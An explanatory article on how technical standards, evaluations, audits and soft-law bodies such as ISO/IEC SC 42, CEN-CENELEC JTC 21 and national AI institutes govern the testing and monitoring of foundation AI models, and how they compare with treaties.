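# Technical standards for evaluating and monitoring foundation AI models, and their use in place of treaties

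## What standards, evaluations and soft law are

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body publishes common rules, methods or definitions. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Engineers and officials have long written standards for paper, food hygiene and wireless networks, and for about a decade also for artificial intelligence. The hardest subject so far is the foundation model, a large, many-purpose AI model of the kind that powers chatbots and coding agents. A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. No worldwide treaty governs foundation models, and governments that want these models tested before release and monitored afterwards have instead relied on standards and looser documents such as codes of conduct.

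In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) surveyed twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the European Union. They found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

### Four kinds of technical standard

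According to *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from the Croatian standards institute (HZN), a document is a standard only if its drafters reached consensus on it and a recognised body approved it. A government laboratory or a group of companies can publish excellent advice on testing without meeting either condition. Such advice is a best-practice document, and may later be used in developing a standard. A document's title may not show whether it is a standard, since the glossary allows a "code of practice" to be a standard, part of one, or neither. Unlike a standard, a technical regulation is binding. An authority adopts it, and it may refer to a standard or include the standard's text.

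Standards bodies classify their output in various ways. *Types of standards*, from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists ten types. Four kinds matter most for foundation models.

A terminology standard defines what a word means. "A4", for example, means a sheet of 210 by 297 millimetres, so printer makers and paper mills can make compatible products without consulting each other. A terminology standard for AI defines words like "incident". If two regulators count different things as incidents, their figures can't be compared.

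A test-method standard specifies how to measure something, but not what result is acceptable. For example, car makers measure fuel consumption on a fixed driving cycle, with the same speeds and stops for every car. This lets buyers compare makers' figures, but it doesn't set a limit on how much fuel a car may use. The method can be very detailed; EVS mentions sampling, statistics and the sequence of tests.

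A performance threshold is a level that a product has to reach. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* gives the example of how accurate a medical device must be before people can deem it safe for use in healthcare. The Hub groups test methods and performance requirements together, and a single document can contain both, but for AI it is useful to separate them. Engineers might agree on how to measure whether a model helps a novice write malicious software but disagree about what score should stop a release. Choosing that score means deciding how much risk other people should have to bear, which expertise in testing doesn't settle.

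A management-process standard sets requirements for how an organisation works, not for the product it makes. In a food factory, it would cover who cleans the equipment and how often, who keeps the log, and who may stop the line. An inspector can check all of this without testing the food. The AI version might require a developer to name the person who approves a release and to keep records of its risk assessments. A factory that follows its procedures exactly can still produce bad food, though presumably less often.

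### One model, from training to use

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. One example at the time was GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which did passably on many tasks it had not been explicitly trained for. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model". The legal definition, quoted in *General-purpose AI models* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German federal regulator, requires "significant generality" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks". It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a foundation model can fall outside the legal definition.

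Foundation models are awkward to standardise because they have no single purpose. A standard can set an accuracy threshold for a device that reads X-rays because everybody knows what the device is for. Schwab and colleagues point out that a foundation model's capabilities come from training and pass to every system built on it, so the risks are not visible from any one application.

Suppose a company has trained such a model, called Alder. Before releasing it, the staff want to know whether it can find security holes in software. They give it forty programs with known flaws, a set of tools and an hour of computing time per program, and they allow five attempts at each. Alder finds the flaw in twelve. This is an evaluation, a planned test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. The tools, the hour and the five attempts are part of the test set-up,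 and the result means very little without them, since Alder might have found the flaw in twenty programs if it had ten hours for each.

The company publishes the result and adds that it trained Alder on no customer data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for an outsider's check of whether such a claim is true, as distinct from an evaluation, which measures a property. An "audit" is broader. A qualified party systematically examines a company's activities, records, technology and claims to give others assurance that the information is accurate or that the company meets the applicable standards. Alder's auditors would read the internal test logs, ask staff whether anyone had dropped unfavourable runs, and find out who can copy the model's files.

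Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit can establish little without meaningful safety and security standards and strong reasons for companies to comply. They propose four levels of assurance, which differ in the depth of the audit. Auditors could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

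An insurer now asks the company for proof that it manages its risks. The company hires a certifier, who compares its procedures with a named management standard and issues a certificate without testing Alder. Certification is a written statement by an independent body that an organisation, process or product meets a named standard. People confuse it with auditing because a certifier usually carries out some sort of audit, but an audit can also end in criticism and no certificate. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier is competent. Conformity assessment is the umbrella term for any check that stated requirements are met, including a check by the maker itself.

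After Alder goes on sale, customers connect it to their email and bank accounts and ask it for things no tester thought of. The company adjusts the model in March and again in April. Monitoring is the continuing observation of a model and its effects once it is in use, through methods such as incident reports or automated checks for changes in behaviour. Unlike in an evaluation, users rather than testers choose the tasks, and some of those users are trying to cause harm. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks", and they want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them fail. This must also apply to Alder's evaluation result of twelve out of forty.

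### Obligation, precision and delegation

If no law or contract required the company in Alder's story to do any of this, it was acting under soft law. Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, defines soft law as instruments that set substantive expectations but that governments cannot directly enforce. He includes private standards, codes of conduct, professional guidelines and certification programmes.

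Inside one country the contrast with hard law is fairly clear, because courts and agencies enforce the hard kind. Between states there is often no court with the power to do so, and the contrast blurs. In 2000 the legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal, with several colleagues, replaced the single dividing line with three scales. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, define them as follows:

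- **Obligation** is the degree to which a rule legally binds states or other actors, which opens their conduct to scrutiny under the general rules and procedures of international law.
- **Precision** is the degree to which the text defines, without ambiguity, what they must, may or may not do.
- **Delegation** is the degree to which third parties, such as courts, arbitrators or agencies, have authority to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and possibly make further rules.

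Each scale can vary independently of the others. Precision is also different from strictness. A footnote in the same article illustrates this with two rules for drivers, "drive slowly" and a limit of 55 miles per hour. If drivers normally do 50 and take "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour below normal, the vague rule produces slower traffic.

Abbott and colleagues rate a range of arrangements as simply high or low on each scale, and they acknowledge that this throws away the degrees in between. Five of their ratings:

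| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Technical standards | Low | High | Low |
| Group of Seven | Low | Low | Low |

Technical standards and the Vienna Convention are opposites on the first two scales. The A4 standard specifies paper size to the millimetre, but a mill that cuts its paper to another size breaks no law. The Vienna Convention bound the states that joined it, but most of its substantive commitments were general, even hortatory. A second treaty, the Montreal Protocol, added precise rules two years later.

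Vague treaty commitments are common. Article VI of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards disarmament, and a side agreement to the North American Free Trade Agreement required governments to "provide for high labor standards". Abbott and colleagues observe that some such provisions are so general that nobody can meaningfully assess compliance, and that the vagueness is usually deliberate. States mostly interpret their own obligations when no third party has the authority to do so. Vagueness does less damage where states have delegated that authority. Europe's early competition rules were mostly imprecise, but European courts and officials had the authority to interpret them and over time built up a detailed body of law.

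(There is a trap in the vocabulary. Legal theorists often use "standard" for a deliberately open-ended instruction, such as "do not drive recklessly", and contrast it with a precise "rule". A technical standard usually sits at the precise end, so it is closer to what they would call a set of rules.)

Some lawyers reject the scales. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, cite Jan Klabbers, who holds that law cannot be "more or less binding". They reply that each view is right at a different stage. A judge reading a text after a dispute has arisen must decide whether it binds. Negotiators drafting a text can choose how firmly to commit themselves, how precisely to word it and whom to trust with its interpretation. Someone deciding between a standard and a treaty is in the negotiators' position, so the scales are the better tool for that decision. However, they broaden the meaning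 of "soft". For Abbott and Snidal, an arrangement starts to be soft once it is weak on any one scale, which would make the Vienna Convention soft law. Marchant uses the term more narrowly and excludes binding treaties, however vague.

The scales also describe only a rule's form. Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave out how demanding a rule is and whether anyone obeys it. Shaffer and Pollack pass on a related warning from the legal scholar Kal Raustiala that compliance, which means only that conduct matches the rule, is different from effectiveness, which means that the rule caused the conduct. A binding treaty that requires only what states were already doing will therefore have perfect compliance and no effect, while a voluntary standard could change a whole industry.

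Standards and treaties also differ in how they reach companies, which the three scales do not measure. Treaties bind states, but most developers of foundation models are companies, so a treaty would usually reach them only after each government had passed its own law to implement it. A company in any country can adopt a standard as soon as a standards body publishes it.

### Standards where there might have been a treaty

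According to Abbott and colleagues, texts that are precise but not binding tend to appear in two situations. In the first, the parties only need to coordinate, and each has a reason to follow the standard as long as it expects the others to. For example, a paper mill that ignored the A4 standard would lose sales because its customers own A4 printers. In the second, a binding rule would have been useful but was not politically feasible. It is unclear which situation applies to foundation models. Agreeing on shared terms and test methods looks like coordination, since both developers and regulators gain from figures they can compare. A threshold that would hold back a profitable release looks much more like the second situation, because a developer that ignores it may reach the market before one that complies.

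Other fields face the same trade-off between soft and hard law. In Shaffer and Pollack's account of the literature, soft law is easier to negotiate and revise, and it intrudes less on sovereignty. Hard law makes promises more credible because breaking them has more serious consequences, and it can come with bodies that monitor and enforce it, but states bargain over it long and fiercely and then find it difficult to change. Standards can also take years to develop, as Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* acknowledges, even if later updates come faster, as they have for Wi-Fi. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business group that favours standards, recommends in *AI governance and standards* (2025) that lawmakers refer to them, but adds that they cannot extend a regulation and are "not a substitute for the role of governments".

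For foundation models, the question is what governments gain and lose by using a standard instead of a treaty.

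## The formal standards bodies and how they write AI standards

Most bodies that can issue a formal AI standard are not governments. The two best known, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are associations in Geneva whose members are national standards organisations, one for each country. China's is a state agency, while Germany's (DIN) and America's (ANSI) are private. DIN casts Germany's vote on an AI standard after the companies, universities and others on its AI committee discuss it, and no minister or parliament has to approve the text.

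ISO and IEC write standards for information technology in a joint committee, JTC 1. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2025), it has 47 participating members, which vote and together send more than 4,500 experts, and 58 observing members, which mostly follow the work and comment. Its AI subcommittee, SC 42, first met in April 2018, and by December 2020 ISO listed 31 participating members. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) gave the expected attendance at SC 42's April 2026 plenary as more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts.

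National bodies appoint experts to working groups, where the experts write and debate the text as individuals. The national bodies then vote on the result.

### From proposal to publication

ISO numbers the stages of a project. For an International Standard, the ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook that the two organisations share, prescribe this path:

1. Preliminary (stage 00). The committee explores a subject that is not ready for drafting.
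2. Proposal (stage 10). A national body or the committee itself submits a form with the scope and the reasons for the project. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve it, and in a committee of SC 42's size at least five must promise to send experts.
3. Preparatory (stage 20). A working group writes a draft.
4. Committee (stage 30). National bodies comment on the draft, and the group revises it until the committee reaches consensus.
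5. Enquiry (stage 40). All ISO and IEC members may vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
6. Approval (stage 50). Members vote yes or no on the final text, with the same thresholds. They skip this vote if the enquiry led to no technical changes.
7. Publication (stage 60).

Abstentions do not count in any of these votes. The proposal vote alone takes about three months. For one project on generative AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024) set a voting period from 29 October 2024 to 22 January 2025. According to the form, proposals without adequate justification "risk rejection".

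A Technical Specification skips the enquiry among all ISO and IEC members and needs two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members. Committees choose this form when the technology is still changing, or when they expect to agree on an International Standard later but can't yet. Like an International Standard, a Technical Specification can contain requirements, but the committee has to review it within three years instead of five.

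Members can reach consensus at any of these stages without being unanimous. At a plenary in Versailles in October 2024, SC 42 passed a resolution on a proposed template for documenting the ethical implications of an AI application, despite objections from Germany and the United Kingdom and abstentions from Australia and Brazil (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024).

Projects run on tracks of 18, 24 or 36 months. In *Opening Plenary Report*, Filip (2024), the head of SC 42's working group on trustworthiness, asked the Versailles meeting to move two projects to the 36-month track, one of them from the 18-month track. Some projects take longer than 36 months. SC 42 agreed in April 2020 to ballot ISO/IEC 5259-4, a standard on data quality for machine learning, and approved its project plan that October (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). ISO and IEC published the standard in 2024, by which time OpenAI had released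 ChatGPT.

JTC 1 has a faster process for groups that already have a finished text. Approved outside consortia can submit their specifications for a vote, and the World Wide Web Consortium has turned several web specifications into ISO/IEC standards this way.

### Two projects on testing language models

ISO/IEC 42119-8 is Singapore's proposal for testing generative AI systems that take a written prompt and return text, such as chatbots and coding assistants. Singapore proposed it because methods for assessing these systems are fragmented and model developers are among those asking for common ones, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, the proposal as posted by the British standards body BSI. Singapore had its own testing tools to build on. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia names several, including the AI Verify Toolkit and a starter kit for testing applications that use language models.

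The vote on the proposal closed on 10 June 2025, according to the ISO/IEC catalogue entry. The project started on 12 September 2025 in a working group that SC 42 shares with JTC 1's software engineering subcommittee, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*. The plenary in Singapore was due to discuss it on 20–24 April 2026. In June, ISO still listed it at stage 20.00, the first step of the preparatory stage, with a working group draft. A 36-month track starting in September 2025 would end in September 2028.

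Enterprise Singapore somewhat overstated the project's status and novelty when it called it "a new international standard" and the first of its kind for testing generative AI. The project is a draft Technical Specification, and a United Nations agency had published a framework for assessing foundation models the month before.

The drafters also have to avoid contradicting other SC 42 projects. One of these, ISO/IEC 23282, deals with evaluating natural language processing, and its scope includes the systems that Singapore wants to cover. Under the proposal, the new text would refer to that one and fill only the gaps. Two earlier parts of the 42119 series are further along. ISO/IEC (2025) listed part 2, an overview of testing AI systems, as under publication in August 2025. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that makes AI benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), says it takes part in standards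 work because "standards are made by those in the room". It reports that parts 2 and 3 both cite its benchmarks as examples, and that it is now helping to draft part 8.

The other project, ISO/IEC 26200 (*Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models*), was a proposal for an International Standard when voting on it closed on 9 December 2025. By 27 January 2026, ISO/IEC listed it as a preliminary item, which is an earlier stage. Projects usually move from preliminary item to proposal, as a reliability project did in Filip's report.

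Neither catalogue entry gives a reason. A proposal that wins its vote normally goes on to stage 20, so most likely this one lost its vote or its backers withdrew it to rework it. Its scope would have given national bodies reasons to hesitate. It covers test methods, bias, risk management, security, deployment and regulatory alignment in a single document, for sectors from healthcare to finance, so it overlaps with several projects SC 42 already had. It also excludes "proprietary language models", which would leave out the models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

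### Other bodies that write AI standards

SC 42 has rivals and partners. ITU-T is the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency mentioned above, and its members are states. According to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*, it approved Recommendation F.748.77 on 14 December 2025 and published it on 11 March 2026. (ITU-T calls its standards recommendations.)

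In Europe, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission has asked it for harmonised standards, which companies can follow to show that they comply with EU law. *Standards development for the EU AI Act* (2025) counted 11 published standards and 32 in progress in March 2025. The Commission's request covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants, but not foundation models as such, which EU law leaves to a separate code of practice for now.

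ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, admits companies directly. The European Commission did not send ETSI its request for AI standards, reportedly because officials thought that American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. IEEE, an engineers' association based in the United States, also writes standards without going through national delegations. China has its own national committees under a state administration.

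| Body | Members | Who decides | Work on evaluating AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU-T | States; companies and universities join in lesser categories | Mostly consensus; only states vote on contested texts | General framework for assessing foundation models (F.748.77) | Published March 2026 |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European national standards bodies | National bodies, in a formal vote after a public enquiry | Standards for high-risk AI systems under EU law | None cited in the EU's Official Journal by February 2026 |
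| ETSI | Companies, public agencies, universities | Members, with weighted votes; national bodies for full European Standards | Baseline security requirements for AI models and systems (TS 104 223) | Published 2025 |
| IEEE | Individual engineers and companies | A balloting group, with 75 percent in favour | Handling bias in algorithms (IEEE 7003) | Published January 2025 |
| China's national committees | Companies, research institutes, state agencies | Committee members vote; the state issues the standard | Metrics and methods for evaluating large models (GB/T 45288.2) | Published 2025 |

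ITU-T comes closest to a treaty negotiation, since states have the last word. Even so, its recommendations are voluntary.

### Which countries take part

JTC 1 wants more developing countries to participate, but on its November 2024 list of SC 42 officers, people from North America, Europe, Japan and Australia held 15 of the 17 posts. People from China and South Africa held the other two.

China has considerable influence by measures other than posts. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports, citing China's market regulator, that the country has led work on 29 general AI standards and 49 for particular industries. The total is weak evidence of influence over the testing of foundation models, because the industry standards concern subjects such as smart cities and manufacturing, and the regulator did not explain what counts as leading. But given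 that total, "rich countries dominate" is too simple a description. China is also promoting its domestic standards abroad. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (Fu, 2026) reports that China has issued the first 15 of its national AI standards in foreign-language editions.

Counting participants by country can also obscure who employs them. JTC 1 lists SC 42's chair under the United States because ANSI nominated him, but Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identifies him as a vice president of the research arm of Huawei, the Chinese technology company.

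### How many work for companies

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates lobbying, argues that large technology companies dominate JTC 21 and so write the rules for their own products. CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of participants, so the group searched LinkedIn and other websites for people who said, or whose colleagues said, that they worked on the committee. It found 143 people, of whom 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55 percent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. More than half of the corporate participants represented European companies, most of which had only one participant. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the committee.

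The European Commission (2025) answered that inclusiveness was a priority. It also acknowledged, in a passage that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes, that "industry still represents the majority of participants", and said this was natural for highly technical documents. A year later, it gave a different account to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Its February 2026 reply cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025. By that count, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

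Neither figure covers the whole membership. The Commission had put the membership at more than 200, so the LinkedIn search missed a good part of it. A consultant looking for clients surely has more reason than a civil servant to advertise their membership, although Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to assume a bias in who does. The Commission gave no response rate for the questionnaire, the results are on a platform that requires a login, and "independents" may include self-employed consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory would have put on the other side. The official membership list can't settle the matter because it shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them.

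National bodies cast the votes, so a head count may be the wrong measure. Each body forms its position in a national committee, and a multinational can join the committee in every country where it has a branch. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French and British AI committees, and 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch one. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. Heads of delegation must present the position their national committee has agreed, even if their employer prefers another, but they can influence that position.

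Far fewer people do the drafting. An officer of one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write. Another expert described people from seven countries who raised their hands to make very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. Both accounts are anonymous, and CEN and CENELEC don't publish minutes to check them against.

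### What it costs to take part

Companies pay a membership fee to each national body they join, and experts usually cover their own travel. The time required is a larger burden than these expenses. Most of the experts consulted for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) identified prohibitive barriers to meaningful civil society participation, including the time commitment. One participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

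The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers in standard-setting. According to the Commission, average yearly funding ranges from €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, for all their work on standards, not only AI. A Commission evaluation found that the money covers most of their costs. None of the four has a vote, but they have some influence over the drafting because Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for the risk management and quality management standards.

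ISO also charges for the finished texts, typically between about 100 and 250 Swiss francs for a standard of this kind, while ITU-T and ETSI publish theirs for free. The price is trivial for a company, but it puts off researchers and journalists who want to know what a standard requires. JTC 1 acknowledges in its business plan that one reason many new standards start in consortia instead is that consortia offer free texts. In April 2023 SC 42 supported a request to make its AI terminology standard free. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that have become part of EU law.

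### Whether company influence changes the text

The international standard for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, defines risk as risk to the organisation, while EU law is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. An expert who sat on both SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, and JTC 21, its European counterpart, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the ISO/IEC definition would have let companies balance human rights against profit, and that nobody in SC 42 had challenged it. American companies pressed JTC 21 to adopt the standard unchanged. The dispute delayed work on the European quality management standard by more than a year.

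But the companies did not succeed. JTC 21 agreed to review the text line by line and depart from it where EU law required, and the Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable for that part of the law. The case is evidence of influence inside SC 42 and of an external check on it, because EU law set out what the standard had to achieve and the Commission could reject the result. SC 42 has no such authority above it when it writes a standard for worldwide use.

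In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Karen Yeung and Patricia Shaw argue that the European process lacks adequate public scrutiny for standards that affect fundamental rights. The article accepts that the process works well for product compatibility and minimum levels of health and safety. Standards for evaluating foundation models fall somewhere between these two kinds. Company engineers know best how to test a model, and excluding them would produce a worse method, but that expertise gives them no special claim to set the thresholds.

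Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. The Commission replied that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It added that applying its own conflict-of-interest rules to the committee would shut out the AI companies whose expertise the work needs. The Ombudsman pointed out in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had never decided whether the public may see minutes and lists of participants.

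On 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before it approves them (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage the standards bodies to be more open. The Commission says that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations responsible for their own rules of procedure.

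## Standards written outside the formal bodies, by government institutes and companies

Much of the text on testing the most capable models comes from government institutes and groups of companies, which have better access to the models than the standards committees do. Developers let a few institutes test a model before its release, whereas most committee experts first see it when the public does. Government institutes also have knowledge that others may lack. To judge whether a model would help someone build a chemical weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard, and governments keep much of that secret. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cites this kind of national-security expertise as a reason for governments to do their own testing.

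The government institutes also work faster than the formal standards bodies. In June 2026, drafting had barely begun on Singapore's ISO/IEC project on testing generative AI. A network of government institutes met in San Diego in December 2025, published its points of agreement on automated testing in February 2026 and finished a guidance document in July. Only the network's ten members had to agree on the document, so it is a best-practice document and not a formal standard.

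Such a document can later become part of a formal standard, often because the same organisations work on both. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the company's seats in SC 42 and in a consortium led by NIST, the US standards agency. Drafters of formal standards can also cite outside work, as those in SC 42 have done with MLCommons benchmarks. Alternatively, a consortium can submit a finished text through JTC 1's faster process. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, did this with a format for listing a program's components, which became ISO/IEC 5962 in 2021.

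### The American and British institutes

The American institute, part of NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. That month the Secretary of Commerce told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). In September 2026 President Trump ordered all departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though only the name seems to have changed. Taxpayers fund CAISSI, the Secretary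 of Commerce directs it, and it cannot fine a developer or stop a release.

The British institute, AISI, dates from November 2023 and is a directorate of the government's science ministry, so ministers set its budget and remit. In October 2026 it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, a plan for working out new practices and controls with developers. Some of the most urgent of these address risks that now arise during a model's development, before most testing takes place. AISI expects the work to produce best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and says it does not want to impose requirements on developers.

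AISI could not impose standards on companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill. Companies' willingness to share models also turned out to depend partly on the US government. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI regained access only after 17 days. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of a "power to stop".

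AISI also has influence through Inspect, its free program for running evaluations, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators use, including some in the United States. Evaluators who use Inspect adopt some of its conventions for running and scoring tests, so those conventions can spread without a committee voting on them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the industry standard if the government keeps paying for it.

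### The international network

The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science are the institutes of Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator.

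In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document, which is for outside evaluators and builds on NIST guidance. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), agreement among the institutes should make evaluations easier to compare, and the members will turn next to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf.

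The network is the nearest thing to an intergovernmental drafting body for tests of the most capable models, but it cannot make its members follow its guidance, let alone companies. China, which has some of the strongest developers outside the United States, is not a member. The United States does not treat the network as neutral either. NIST says that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A worldwide treaty would need China's signature, and guidance written in these terms is unlikely to attract it.

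### A benchmark that outsiders cannot read

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary government review of how well new models can carry out cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how it works. A small group of national-security officials builds a classified benchmark with a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models meet the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks the developer of such a model for up to 30 days of access before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order does not publicly define a covered model or give criteria for choosing the partners.

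Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. On the day they were due to brief companies on it, the news site Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details and that the White House would not say whether it planned to publish them. A company that was not invited might have to decide whether to join the scheme without having read its rules.

An unpublished framework is not a technical standard in the formal sense, but secret standards do exist in a looser sense. For decades the NSA has set limits, under the name TEMPEST, on the stray radio signals that computers for classified work may emit. Some of the limits are classified, and manufacturers with security clearance build to them. This works because the government writes the limits, checks the equipment, buys it and suffers the loss if a limit is wrong. But with foundation models, much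 of the loss would fall on hospitals, banks and foreign governments, which cannot find out what the NSA tested.

Evaluators have serious reasons to keep some of their work secret. The British trade association techUK (2024) said that AISI would not disclose its methods or detailed results, to prevent manipulation. A developer that had the test questions could train its model on them, and publishing a set of cyberattack tasks might also help attackers. The Canadian member of the international network argues for as much openness as possible but accepts "selective disclosure", in which evaluators withhold dangerous data but publish their aims and methods.

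The government could probably describe in plain words which abilities the benchmark covers and how much ability is too much, without revealing the questions. A developer that knew the threshold might tune a model to score just below it and so avoid the 30 days. If the benchmark measures real ability, that model really is less capable, and the developer has done roughly what the threshold was for. But if a developer can lower the score without lowering the ability, the test is faulty, and hiding the threshold would do little to fix it.

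The Federation of American Scientists objects mainly that the NSA both sets and applies the criteria, and that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes that the evaluation standards be assessed by federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have staff with security clearance and do not depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would keep the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The outside assessment would take some time but make errors less likely. A regulator in Tokyo or a small developer in Texas would still have no standard to follow. Officials with clearance can use the framework as an acceptance test, but it cannot take the place of a treaty because other countries cannot adopt it.

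### Groups that companies run

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety practices for the most capable models. Its members fund it through fees. MLCommons, a benchmark consortium, has a wider membership that includes universities and chip makers. Its influence comes from its tests, because a company that wants a score comparable with its rivals' has to run the benchmark by MLCommons' rules.

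OpenAI helped to found the Appia Foundation in June 2026, and the Linux Foundation hosts it. According to OpenAI, Appia will write free specifications that turn international standards and established frameworks into criteria for outside assessors. It does not plan to compete with ISO. These criteria will determine much of what a standard requires in practice. For example, a standard might require "appropriate" testing before release, and whoever writes the criteria decides whether two days of testing by the developer's own staff is enough.

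The table includes the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which the next part describes.

| Body | Who pays | Who decides | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | US taxpayers | Secretary of Commerce | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK taxpayers | Ministers | None |
| International network | Each government pays for its own institute | The ten members, by agreement | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Member companies | No legal penalties |
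| MLCommons | Mainly member companies | Its board and working groups | Can reject benchmark results that break its rules |
| Appia Foundation | Probably member companies, as in other Linux Foundation projects | Probably the same companies | None of its own; an assessor could report that a company falls short |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Unsettled | Unsettled; three companies are designing it | None announced |

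### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a body for the most capable AI models similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the non-governmental regulator of American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules for the firms, inspects them and is funded largely by their fees. The Trump administration was also considering a FINRA-like body for AI, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)).

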